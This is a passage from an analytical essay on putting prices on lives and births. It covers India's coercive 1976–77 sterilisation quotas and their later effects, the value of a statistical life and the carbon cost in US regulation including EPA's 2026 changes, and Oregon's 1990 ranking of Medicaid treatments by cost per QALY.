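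| | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209% |
| Maharashtra | 562,000 | 833,000 | 148% |
| Tamil Nadu | 500,000 | 569,756 | 114% |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |
| Jammu and Kashmir | 31,000 | 15,794 | 51% |
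| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |

Madhya Pradesh had carried out 112,000 sterilisations the year before, so its total rose about ninefold. Sanjay Gandhi had the most influence in Delhi and the northern states around it, where his mother had picked the chief ministers. Most of the operations in the national total took place within about six months. Officials recorded 1.7 million in September 1976 alone.

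The Shah Commission received 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations, though it didn't establish the cause of every death. Pelras and Renk cite a lower count of 1,690 deaths from the same inquiry, along with 110,701 reports of operations on people who were ineligible under the programme's own rules because they were unmarried, over 55 or had fewer than two children.

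### How the quotas reached teachers and police

*Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, a study based on the Shah Commission's reports, describes how chief ministers who wanted to please Sanjay Gandhi raised the targets the central government had set, until the states' own targets added up to more than twice the official total. Uttar Pradesh raised its target from 400,000 to 1.5 million. It carried out 837,000 sterilisations, double the central target but little more than half its own.

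No state had enough health workers for the sterilisation campaign. Andhra Pradesh had raised its target from 400,000 to 600,000 sterilisations, which it divided among 22 districts and then among individual employees. A doctor at a rural health centre had to produce 375 cases in ten months and a nurse-midwife 50. Each teacher or lecturer had to find 20 people a year. Bihar's most senior civil servant extended the work to village officials, supply inspectors and municipal staff, few of whom had any medical training.

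The state governments then tied the quotas to pay and careers. Bihar stopped the salaries of primary school teachers who fell short, and Uttar Pradesh gave itself the power to do the same to any government employee. Rajasthan included sterilisation results in the confidential reports that determined district officers' promotion, a method that Chinese governments also used with growth targets. Assam ordered the dismissal of family-planning educators who missed their quotas. Haryana told its eligible employees to be sterilised by the end of 1976, starting with those who had three or more children.

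Those officials passed the pressure on to people with less power. Ticket inspectors offered fare dodgers a vasectomy instead of a fine or jail, contractors threatened to withhold labourers' wages, and teachers threatened to lower pupils' marks if their parents refused. In Karnataka a senior police officer ordered his men to send arrested beggars to hospital for sterilisation. The men of Uttawar, a village in Haryana, asked to postpone sterilisation until after the harvest. On 6 November 1976 police surrounded the village and arrested them for supposed anti-national activities. The police took them to a clinic, where staff sterilised them despite doctors' objections that some were ineligible.

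About three-quarters of the year's sterilisations were vasectomies, which are quicker and safer than the operation on women. Men were also easier to find in public and to threaten through their jobs. Most of the victims were poor and illiterate, and many were from lower castes. Households also needed sterilisation certificates to obtain ration cards, housing, irrigation and public health care, which mattered most to people who couldn't buy them elsewhere.

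The quotas also encouraged gaming. Singh and Vincent think that over-reporting was limited, although officials had an incentive to invent operations. Most of the operations were real, but the quotas rewarded even those that would prevent few births. Enke had valued a vasectomy at almost twice as much when the man's wife was 25 as when she was 35. A schoolteacher got the same credit for either, and also for a widower of 60, whose operation would probably prevent no births.

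### Vaccination, violence and birth rates afterwards

In 2002, during a polio epidemic in northern India, some parents refused the oral vaccine because they had heard it would make their children sterile. Pelras and Renk tested whether the Emergency had created such distrust much earlier. Using a 1982 survey of rural households in 16 states, they compared children born after April 1976 with their older siblings and with older children in the same village. They then examined whether the gap was wider in states that had exceeded their sterilisation targets by more.

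In a state that had performed twice its target number of sterilisations, the chance that a child had received any vaccine fell by 17% compared with a state that had exactly met its target. The chance of having the triple vaccine, against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, fell by 34%. The evidence for the 34% fall is weaker, because the comparison between siblings would show a gap at least that large about 22% of the time by chance alone. The 17% figure depends on the assumption that the usual age for a first vaccine didn't vary with coercion, since the younger children had had less time to get vaccinated.

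Singh and Vincent looked for effects on violence, using police records from 199 districts between 1972 and 2013. They measured coercion by how sharply the share of sterilised couples rose in 1976–77, then compared the change in crime in the more coercive half of the districts with the change in the other half. Murders rose by 17% more in the more coercive half and reported rapes by 33% more, but property crime did not rise.

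Part of the increase in reported rapes may mean that more women went to the police. Murder figures depend less on reporting, and the two groups of districts showed no clear difference in murder trends beforehand. But the earlier data covered only four years, and the more coercive districts also had lower literacy. The effect remained after adjusting for such differences. Most people arrested for these crimes in later decades were too young to have been sterilised in 1976, so the paper suggests that humiliation and harsher attitudes towards women passed from one generation to the next. This is plausible, but the data can't show it.

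Singh and Vincent found no evidence in household surveys that coercive sterilisation had reduced fertility, which was the campaign's purpose. This doesn't prove that the campaign had no effect, but if millions of operations had prevented many births, they should have left some trace. Men who had vasectomies during the Emergency were about 35 on average, and many may already have had all the children they wanted.

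### Sen and the case for firmness

The Indian economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument against coercion, notably in *Development as Freedom* (1999). He held that the freedom to decide whether to have children matters in itself, so a government needs a very strong reason to override it. He also argued that coercion doesn't reliably bring birth rates down faster than educating women, giving them paid work and keeping their children alive. In 1979, when China introduced its one-child policy, women there had an average of 2.8 children, compared with 3.0 in the Indian state of Kerala. By 1991 the figure was 2.0 in China and 1.8 in Kerala, which had high female literacy and used no compulsion. Sen thought the Emergency had made people distrust family planning altogether, and that India's birth rate stagnated until about 1985 as a result.

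Kerala was also one of only two large states that missed their sterilisation targets in 1976–77, and officials' pay and promotion depended on meeting those targets.

Those who wanted a firmer policy replied that poor countries could not wait. Indira Gandhi said in January 1976 that India had to act "to prevent the doubling of our population in a mere 28 years". Her health minister, Karan Singh, argued that year that it was impractical to wait for education and development to lower the birth rate, since population growth was holding them back. Livingstone, although he criticised Enke, gave some support to the argument for speed. He argued that a birth prevented now also prevents births in the next generation, so on a crowded island whose population doubles every 25 years it must be worth acting early.

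Kerala may also be a poor guide to Uttar Pradesh, which could not become as literate in a few years. Sen responded by citing Tamil Nadu, where the fertility rate fell from 3.5 to 2.2 between 1979 and 1991 with an active but cooperative family-planning programme. I doubt that one more state is enough to answer the objection, but the need for speed is still a weak defence of the Emergency because there is little sign that it lowered fertility.

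The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made a more principled case for compulsion. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) he claimed that parents enjoy the benefits of a large family while everyone shares the costs, so appeals to conscience will fail. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", as with taxes. If the costs to others are large enough, this is a serious reason to discourage births, though a tax on large families would fall partly on the children in them. But Indians had not agreed to the coercion used during the Emergency, as Hardin's argument required. When they could vote again in March 1977, Indira Gandhi's party lost every seat in Delhi, Haryana and Uttar Pradesh, but gained seats in Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The new government removed "family planning" from the health ministry's name, but the central government kept setting contraception targets until 1996.

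## The dollar value of a life in American regulation

American agencies routinely put a price on preventing a death, as Enke did on preventing a birth. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Department of Transportation proposes an expensive safety rule, its economists usually multiply the number of deaths they estimate the rule will prevent by a standard sum, now generally more than $10 million. The result often makes up most of the rule's benefits, so whether the rule passes a cost-benefit test depends heavily on the sum used.

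### Reagan's order and its limits

Jimmy Carter had already told agencies to analyse the costs of their major rules. Within a month of taking office, Ronald Reagan issued *Executive Order 12291* (1981), which barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs, and required them to choose the objectives with the largest net benefit. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, identifies this decision rule as the break with earlier orders.

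A rule counted as "major" mainly if its effect on the economy was $100 million or more a year. The agency had to write an analysis of each major rule's benefits and costs, who would receive or bear them, and any cheaper alternatives. It sent the analysis to the White House budget office at least 60 days before publishing a proposal, and a final version at least 30 days before publishing the rule. If the office objected, the agency had to wait and respond. Bill Clinton replaced the order in 1993 but kept the review, which OIRA carries out, and told agencies to consider fairness and effects they could not quantify. Later presidents of both parties have kept the system.

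Reagan's test applied only "to the extent permitted by law", and the law often doesn't permit it. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm's guide, reviews the Clean Air Act's programmes. The Act's national air quality standards must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider costs when it sets them. For new power plants, cars and hazardous chemicals, EPA considers costs mainly to compare pollution-control technologies, and it doesn't have to show that the health gains are worth the money.

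The calculation therefore has less influence than its prominence suggests. A poor result can delay a rule at the White House or embarrass the agency that wrote it, but nobody can sue to enforce the president's order. The calculation has more legal force at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, because Congress requires cost-benefit analysis for many of its rules. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the commission's rule on window coverings, partly because of arithmetic mistakes in the analysis.

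### Deriving the price from wages

Suppose that two groups of workers have the same skills and do similar jobs, but one job is more dangerous. Each year it kills 15 workers in every 100,000, compared with 5 in the safer job. The extra risk is 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the dangerous job pays $1,420 a year more, then:

value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million

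Together, 10,000 workers receive $14.2 million for accepting a risk that will, on average, kill one more of them each year. None of them has agreed to die for that sum. The figure is an exchange rate between money and small risks, and it would be absurd to apply it to a person facing certain death.

Economists have to separate pay for danger from pay for skill, experience or unpleasant conditions, so they compare large numbers of workers statistically. They also use surveys and the prices of safer cars and of houses near hazardous waste. Kip Viscusi, the economist who brought the method into government, told Merrefield in *W. Kip Viscusi on how the US government assigns monetary value* that the approaches give fairly similar results. One of his surveys for the EPA found that people thought preventing five deaths from bladder cancer was as important as preventing six from traffic accidents,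 presumably because cancer involves a long illness before death.

The $14.2 million in the example comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. Its figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. *EPA = Economic Protection Agency* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that puts EPA's figure at about $11.7 million, and Viscusi would choose about $13 million.

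Wages are an imperfect proxy for how much people value their safety, because some workers don't know how dangerous their jobs are and some have no better offer. Poorer people also accept less money for the same risk, so applying the method strictly would put a lower price on their deaths. Agencies avoid this by using one average value for everyone. That is sensible, but it is a moral choice that departs from the principle of counting what each person would pay.

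### How the price changed decisions

Until the early 1980s, agencies used a much lower figure, a few hundred thousand dollars, which they called the "cost of death". They calculated it by taking what a worker who died would have earned and perhaps adding medical costs and an amount for pain.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration used the cost of death to value lives in its analysis of a rule on hazardous chemicals in the workplace, and found that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. The budget office rejected the rule. Viscusi, whom the government brought in to settle the dispute, replaced the cost of death with his own estimate of $3 million to $4 million. This multiplied the benefits by about ten, so they exceeded the costs. By his account, the White House approved the rule the day after his analysis arrived. He also noticed that other agencies liked his method because it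 gave them ten times the benefits.

A hypothetical rule shows how much can depend on such choices. Each year, it costs industry $350 million and prevents 30 deaths. Ten of the people saved would live another 40 years, and the other 20, all over 70, would live another 10.

| How the agency values the deaths | Benefits | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $1.42 million each, a tenth of the current figure | $43m | −$307m |
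| $14.2 million each | $426m | +$76m |
| $14.2 million each, cut by 37% for people over 70 | $321m | −$29m |
| $700,000 for each year of life, discounted at 3% | $281m | −$69m |
| No dollar value | $0 | −$350m |

The rule prevents the same 30 deaths in every row, but it passes only in the second.

The third row comes from a 2003 proposal by George W. Bush's White House that EPA use a value 37% lower for people over 70. Protesters at EPA hearings called this the "senior death discount", and AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, ran an advertisement showing an older woman with a "37% off!" tag on her glasses. EPA used a lower value in its analysis of an air-pollution plan that year, although one account puts the cut-off at 65. Agencies have avoided discounting older people's lives since. The issue matters to industry because cleaner air mostly saves older people. In 2018, the American Petroleum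 Institute was still asking EPA to consider a lower value.

There was a reasonable case for the discount, since a rule that saves a 30-year-old adds more years of life than one that saves an 80-year-old, and many people would save the younger person if they had to choose. Viscusi has since estimated the value of a single year at $600,000 to $800,000, using a 3% discount rate, according to his abstract as reproduced in Solum (2026), *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*. The fourth row of the table uses the midpoint. But older people may value each remaining year more highly because they have fewer of them. If the metric is justified because it respects people's own valuations, an agency can't assign a lower value to older people's lives just because they have less time left.

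The Consumer Product Safety Commission tried an adjustment in the other direction. In 2024 guidance, it told staff to check how results would change if they valued a child's life at $26 million, twice an adult's. The doubling relied on only four surveys, including samples of parents in Milan and Orlando, and it halved the value of a person's life on their 18th birthday. The commission withdrew the guidance in a February 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026), warning against placing "a thumb on the benefit-cost scale" and against assigning arbitrary costs and benefits. Those criticisms of its guidance were fair, and they apply at least as strongly to what EPA had done the month before.

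### Carbon, foreigners and the future

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of all the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide will cause. Analysts model the world economy with and without the extra ton, work out the difference in damage for each future year, and discount it to the present. An agency can then multiply the result by the number of tons a rule will prevent.

Much of the damage is far in the future, so its value today depends heavily on the discount rate. Damage of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as $138 today at 2%, $52 at 3%, and $1.15 at 7%. Most of the damage also falls outside the United States, so whether harm to foreigners is counted matters just as much.

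Successive presidents have made these choices differently. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide and used a central figure of roughly $40 a ton. The first Trump administration left foreign damage out of its main estimates, as Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* describes. It used discount rates of 3% and 7%, which gave figures between $1 and $7. The Biden administration went back to counting worldwide damage, at first using $51, and in 2023 EPA adopted $190 with a lower discount rate. The benefit of a rule that prevents 10 million tons of emissions is therefore about $400 million, $10 million to $70 million, or $1.9 billion, depending on the administration. Climate science advanced over those years but did not reverse itself as the estimates did.

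In a memorandum the White House lists under 5 May 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to stop considering the economic damage from climate change except where the law "plainly required" it.

A government can reasonably give its own residents priority, since they elect it and pay for its rules. But if every country counts only the damage to its own residents, all of them can end up worse off. Suppose a ton of carbon does $10 of damage in each of ten countries and costs $50 to prevent. Each country will refuse to spend $50 to avoid $10 of damage at home, even though, if all ten prevented a ton, each would spend $50 and avoid $100 of damage.

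These calculations include future people, but at a 7% discount rate, harm to someone a century from now counts for less than a five-hundredth of the same harm today. The usual defence of a high rate is that private investment earns about that much, so a dollar not spent on cutting emissions could grow into far more than the damage it would have prevented. As with the compensation test, the money could make up for the harm to future people, but nobody has to invest it for them.

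### Distributional weights and Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is the budget office's manual for regulatory analysis. The version that the Biden administration issued in November 2023 recommended a default discount rate of 2% and a global point of view, and it allowed agencies to use distributional weights in favour of poorer people. It suggested a formula like the British Treasury's, with a slightly higher power:

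weight = (median income ÷ the person's income)^1.4

People on half the median income get a weight of 2.64, and people on twice the median get 0.38. A rule that would save the first group $80 million a year and cost the second group $120 million fails without weights, because it loses $40 million. With weights, the gains count as $211 million and the losses as $45 million, so the rule passes.

Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could weight costs and benefits by income, and that this would remove a bias against people on low incomes. The bias is real, but the power of 1.4 used to calculate the weights is an estimate that economists dispute, and an official who can choose the power can often choose which rules pass. Agencies also have to avoid correcting for low income twice. A uniform value of a statistical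 life already counts a poor person's death for more than that person's own willingness to pay would, and an income weight would multiply it again.

American agencies had little chance to learn how well the weights worked. President Trump ordered the revision rescinded in January 2025, according to Cordes (2026), an economist who was one of the draft's eight peer reviewers. The restored 2003 version focuses on effects on people living in the United States, and agencies again calculate present values using discount rates of 3% and 7%.

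### EPA stops pricing health gains

In January 2026 EPA published a rule on gas turbines, which power stations and data centres use to generate electricity. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) said the agency was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 means particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. Both pollutants contribute to early deaths.

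EPA gave uncertainty as its reason, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially where staff multiplied tons of pollution by a national average value per ton. This criticism is reasonable, because a ton emitted upwind of a city does more harm than one emitted in a desert. EPA also questioned whether cleaning air that already meets the national standard does much good. It said it would keep counting tons of emissions and return to dollar values once it was confident enough in the modelling.

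The same document gave industry's costs and savings in dollars. Tighter limits on some turbines would cost their operators $19.4 million in present value at a 3% discount rate. Looser limits on certain large, efficient turbines would save between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, mainly on fuel. EPA concluded that the rule would save money overall. The efficient turbines would emit more nitrogen oxides, which help form both ozone and fine particles, but EPA did not put a dollar value on this harm.

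Those fuel savings were uncertain because they depended on EPA's assumptions that companies would build two to four such turbines every five years, run each at 15% of capacity for 30 years, and buy gas at $3.43 per million British thermal units. Resources for the Future, a research group, noted that EPA gave just six lines to the uncertainty in its costs. An agency that can publish a range for fuel savings over three decades can also publish one for deaths.

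The omission may not have mattered much for the turbine rule. Arnold & Porter point out that the law requires EPA to base these limits on technology, so their legal basis was never the dollar value of health benefits. EPA expected the rule as a whole to cut nitrogen oxides by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. But the policy was not limited to turbines. Joselow (2026), in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved When Setting Rules on Air Pollution*, reported for The New York Times that, according to an internal email, the language would go into every proposal from EPA's air office, including the repeal of greenhouse-gas limits on power plants. An EPA spokeswoman replied that "not monetizing does not equal not considering" the effect on health.

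In 2024 EPA tightened the national standard for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. It estimated that in 2032 this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and 290,000 lost workdays, with net benefits of up to $46 billion and as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent. The implied cost is about $600 million. At $10 million each, 4,500 deaths come to $45 billion, so nearly all the benefit comes from the dollar value placed on preventing deaths. Without that value, most of the estimated benefit would disappear from the calculation, while the cost would remain.

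The $77 was the top of EPA's range, but even if it was ten times too high, the standard would still return more than $7 in benefits for each dollar of cost. Uncertainty on that scale is a reason to publish a wide range or to show how wrong the estimate would have to be before costs exceeded benefits, but a poor reason to leave the benefits out.

Viscusi called the change "irresponsible" and expected courts to overturn it as arbitrary. He pointed out that even before 1980 the government had never valued lives at zero. Some people who share EPA's doubts about the old estimates agree with him. *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, argues that EPA used to exaggerate these benefits but that leaving them out altogether can't be the answer. Business groups complain more narrowly that EPA justified limits on pollutants such as mercury mainly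 by the fine particles that the same equipment also removed. That may be a reason to regulate particles directly, but people who avoid a heart attack benefit whichever pollutant the rule targets.

### The courts and the later repeals

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the January change itself. Critics read *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court faulted the agency for ignoring costs, as requiring it to consider benefits as well as costs. But courts can't enforce the presidential orders that require cost-benefit analyses, so a challenger would probably have to contest a particular rule.

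EPA has lost two cases over the 2024 particle standard. It asked a federal appeals court to strike the standard down, partly because the agency's previous leaders had not considered the cost to business, but three judges unanimously refused in June (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). In July, a court gave EPA until early 2027 to identify the areas that breach the standard (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*). The standard's estimated benefits run to tens of billions of dollars, but it has survived under a law that forbids EPA to weigh those benefits against costs.

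EPA also repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 and for power plants in September. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that these repeals, together with a proposed weakening of other vehicle limits, will cause 95,000 early deaths from dirtier air between 2032 and 2050. It puts the health benefits lost from the power plant repeal at more than twice EPA's estimate of the savings. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports that when researchers corrected EPA's assumptions and accounting errors, the agency's projected net benefit from the vehicle repeal became a net loss of $670 billion.

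Such results also depend on models, and Resources for the Future has been a firm critic of EPA's new policy. But the gap between the estimates is far too wide to come from rounding. On the Delaware, the Army engineers inflated the kind of benefit that dam-builders claim, through errors that auditors could trace line by line. The total in EPA's turbine analysis could be misleading even if the arithmetic is correct, because the agency decided beforehand what to add up. The White House office that should catch this problem answers to the same president as EPA.

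### The case for pricing deaths

Putting a price on life has helped justify regulation, though many people object to the practice and some environmentalists have long suspected that it exists to block regulation. Resources for the Future notes that fewer deaths from ozone and fine particles account for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. Regulators could cite the price when industry complained about costs, and the chemicals rule showed that this could persuade even an administration that disliked regulation.

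Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues estimate that cuts in fine particles have added 1.4 years to the average American's life since 1970. Much of that gain came from a statute whose central standards ignore costs, so the price put on a life can't be credited with all of it. The chemicals rule is better evidence of the price's effect, because the rule stayed the same and only the value of a death changed.

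Refusing to put a dollar value on lives doesn't mean regulators will treat them as priceless. Christa Hasenkopf, who directs a clean-air programme at the same university, told Vox in *For EPA Pollution Rules, the Value of Human Health Is Changing* that officials can't compare costs with benefits unless both are in dollars. That slightly overstates the problem, because an agency could report the cost per death prevented and let readers judge whether it was worth paying. EPA's turbine analysis didn't report that figure either. It gave emissions in tons and costs in dollars, but didn't estimate how the rule would affect the number of deaths.

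## Oregon's ranking of medical treatments by cost and benefit

In May 1990 a commission in Oregon ranked about 1,600 medical treatments by cost per extra year of healthy life. The state planned to pay for poor patients' treatments from the top of the list down until the money ran out. The commission only had to rank the treatments and leave the legislature to set a budget, so it didn't need a dollar value for a life, which the EPA needs to compare a rule's health benefits with its costs.

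No patient lost a treatment because of that first list. The commissioners disliked its results and abandoned the formula, and the lists Oregon used from 1993 relied much more on their judgement.

### Covering more people by covering fewer treatments

Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for the poor, left out many poor people in Oregon. Families on welfare generally qualified only if their income was below half the federal poverty line. About 16% of Oregonians had no health insurance. In 1987 the legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants, which helped few people, and put the money towards care for pregnant women. Medicaid then refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia. The public outcry led legislators to look for a more defensible way to choose what to fund, according to Baker's (1999) lecture notes for health administration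 students.

Oregon's 1989 law extended Medicaid to everyone below the poverty line, subject to federal approval, and aimed to make this affordable by covering fewer treatments and using managed care. If money ran short, the state had to stop covering the treatments at the bottom of a ranked list, and could not drop people from the programme or cut doctors' fees instead. The legislature would decide how far down the list to pay but could not change the order. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman, two of the state's own staff, present this as an alternative to rationing by excluding people.

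The commission that drew up the list had eleven members: five doctors, four consumers of health care, a public health nurse and a social worker. Legislators had hoped the list would also set a minimum for private insurance, but it only applied to Medicaid and a related programme for children, so most people who shaped the ranking were never subject to it.

### The 1990 formula

The commission paired each medical condition with a treatment, such as appendicitis with removal of the appendix, and gave each pair a ratio:

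ratio = cost of treatment ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Net benefit is the average improvement in a patient's quality of life, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. The formula uses it to calculate how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a treatment provides, and ranks the treatments with the lowest cost per QALY highest.

*Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces an example from the 1992 evaluation of the plan by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, on surgery for chronic inflammation of the middle ear. Doctors estimated that after five years without surgery, 50% of patients would be in perfect health, 10% would have ear pain or trouble hearing, 25% would have trouble learning and be limited in their recreation, and 15% would be dead. Weighting each outcome by how bad it is gives an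 average score of 0.721 without surgery, compared with 0.962 with surgery, a gain of 0.241. The benefit lasts 69 years, so an operation costing $1,500 yields 16.6 QALYs at about $90 each.

The estimated 15% death rate from untreated ear inflammation looks far too high. If only 1% died, as with surgery, and the other 14% stayed healthy, the cost per QALY would be about $215 instead of $90. Fifty volunteer groups of practitioners, from surgeons to acupuncturists, supplied estimates like these, and they had a reason to be generous when judging their own members' treatments.

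### Asking 1,001 Oregonians

The scores for each outcome came from a telephone survey of 1,001 residents in early 1990. The Office of Technology Assessment describes it in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to its evaluation. Interviewers read out six limits on daily activity and 23 symptoms, and asked people to imagine having each problem permanently and rate it from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The commission then calculated how much each problem reduced a perfect score of 1. It had adapted the questions from a 1970s survey in San Diego, where some of the answers were very different from Oregon's.

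| Problem | Taken off in Oregon | Taken off in San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| In bed, or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 0.560 | 0.077 |
| Using a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control | 0.373 | 0.060 |
| Bad burns over large areas | 0.372 | 0.367 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | 0.370 | 0.290 |
| Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | 0.114 | 0.407 |
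| Wearing glasses | 0.055 | 0.101 |

In Oregon's scoring, a stomach upset counted as about as bad as severe burns, and more than three times as bad as seizures or coma. The low figure for coma probably comes from how the survey asked about it. Interviewers added coma to a description of someone who was already in hospital, confined to bed and unable to eat without help, so it could not lower the score much further. They asked about using a wheelchair as a single change from the best possible health, and people lowered the score much more.

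About 38% of respondents gave some inconsistent answers. Some rated particular problems as better than the "best" health they had described earlier, and eight people rated the best state below the worst. Averages can still be useful despite a fair amount of such noise, and more than half of the comparable scores were within 20% of San Diego's. But the scores for wheelchairs mattered a great deal in the legal dispute that followed.

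### A cream and an operation

Two invented treatments show how the formula works. A cream for a mild rash costs $20 and improves quality of life by 0.05 for four years. An emergency operation costs $12,000 and gives patients who would otherwise die an average of 40 more years at a quality of 0.8.

| | Cost | Net benefit | Years | QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cream | $20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | $100 |
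| Operation | $12,000 | 0.8 | 40 | 32 | $375 |

The operation does each patient 160 times as much good as the cream, but the cream ranks higher because the price of one operation would buy cream for 600 people. Together they would gain 120 QALYs, almost four times as many as the operation provides. Anyone who accepts that small benefits to many people can outweigh a life should accept this ranking, but better data won't persuade people who reject that principle to accept the formula.

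The ranking matters only if the money runs out between the two treatments. If 100 people have the rash, treating them all costs $2,000, and a state with a reasonable budget will then pay for the operations as well. An error in one estimate can also reverse the order. If the cream's benefit lasts one year instead of four, its cost per QALY rises to $400 and it ranks below the operation. A three-year error would make little difference to the operation's score, so the formula was especially sensitive to mistakes about cheap, minor treatments.

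### Dental caps and ectopic pregnancy

The real list had the same problem. The formula rated capping a tooth and life-saving surgery as about equally good value. Baker describes caps for teeth with exposed or nearly exposed pulp as ranking "nearly as high as" surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the mother. Accounts differ on the exact order, and some rank the caps above surgery for appendicitis. Removing an appendix cost only $122 per QALY.

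DiPrete and Coffman report that the results conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, including those who weren't doctors. They cite the treatment of crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, which ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. In their view, the formula could measure the cost of fixing a problem but not the importance of fixing it.

David Eddy, a doctor who specialised in medical decision-making, defended the list in a 1991 article. He pointed out that the choice was between one operation for ectopic pregnancy and caps for 105 teeth, and that critics who compared one tooth with one life were ignoring the cost. He also thought a ranking was useful because it could differ from what people already believed. That is a good reply to someone who is merely surprised by a result, but it is less persuasive when the inputs include a figure like the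 one for deaths from ear inflammation, because a surprising result may then also indicate a mistake.

### The rule of rescue or bad data

David Hadorn, a doctor and health-policy researcher, thought the method itself was at fault. He argued that cost-effectiveness analysis conflicts with the "rule of rescue", people's strong sense of duty to save someone whose life is in immediate danger, almost regardless of the cost. On this view, better data would not make the public accept a list that ranked tooth caps beside emergency surgery.

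The rule combines two ideas. The first is that saving a life matters more than any number of small comforts, which many people would still believe after careful thought. The second, that a person we can see and name has a stronger claim than people we can't, is much harder to defend. Coby Howard's name was in the news, but nobody could name the babies who might die because their mothers had no prenatal care. If the money would save more of those babies, their anonymity is a poor reason to let them die.

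Eddy put more weight on practical faults, such as errors in the cost figures and vague descriptions of health problems. The commission had sorted costs into 14 ranges and used the midpoint of each. It had not discounted future benefits or subtracted the later medical costs a treatment would save. But Eddy disagreed with Hadorn less than this suggests, because according to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter responding to his article, he also faulted the commission for leaving out important values, including the rule of rescue. He suggested asking people how much they valued other people's access to life-saving care and including the answers in the formula. Baker doubts that the public could answer such questions, which seem even harder than the ones in the telephone survey.

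In *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (1996), Tengs, Meyer and colleagues tested how closely the lists followed cost-effectiveness. They used rank correlations, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The 1990 list had a correlation of 0.99 with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data, so the commission had applied its formula almost perfectly. But the list's correlation with estimates from published economic studies was −0.08.

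This is good evidence that the data were poor. If Oregon's figures had been accurate, a list that followed them so closely should have somewhat resembled other researchers' results. The commission then replaced the formula with its own judgement, so the later lists had almost no correlation with Oregon's data. Yet they correlated better with the published cost-effectiveness estimates, at 0.39 in 1991, 0.25 in 1992 and 0.24 in 1993. These correlations are still weak, and published studies covered only a minority of treatments.

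Bad data probably explain many of the list's strangest results, but Hadorn's objection would hold even with accurate data. The formula would still have added up small benefits in the same way, placing some cheap, minor treatments above expensive ones that save lives.

### Seventeen categories and many exceptions

The commission's next list, sent to the legislature in May 1991, no longer used cost per QALY. The commissioners sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories after hearing from the public. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, then maternity care, then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that make little or no difference to quality of life came last. Within each category, the commissioners ranked treatments by net benefit, using the survey scores but not cost.

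Members of the public gave their views at 12 hearings and 47 community meetings. About two-thirds of the people at the community meetings worked in health care, so their views may not have been typical of Oregonians, let alone of the poor people the list would cover.

Finally, the commissioners went through the list line by line and moved treatments that seemed out of place. Their staff thought they had moved about a quarter of the treatments. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, of the treatments it could check, 53% had shifted by at least 25 lines and 24% by at least 100. The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 lines, and the review had moved 30 treatments above that cut-off and 30 below it. Some of the moves corrected obvious errors. For example, drug treatment for a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease fell from line 166 to line 606 because many doctors thought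 it did no good.

A line on the list could also cover very different patients. More than half of the pairs described the treatment only as "medical therapy" or "medical and surgical therapy". Some patients with an excellent chance of recovery would therefore lose coverage because others with the same condition usually did badly, while patients with worse prospects on a higher line would be covered. Doctors also had some influence over coverage, because they could reasonably classify the same recurring illness as acute or chronic, and the choice could change its rank substantially.

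### Washington rejects the plan

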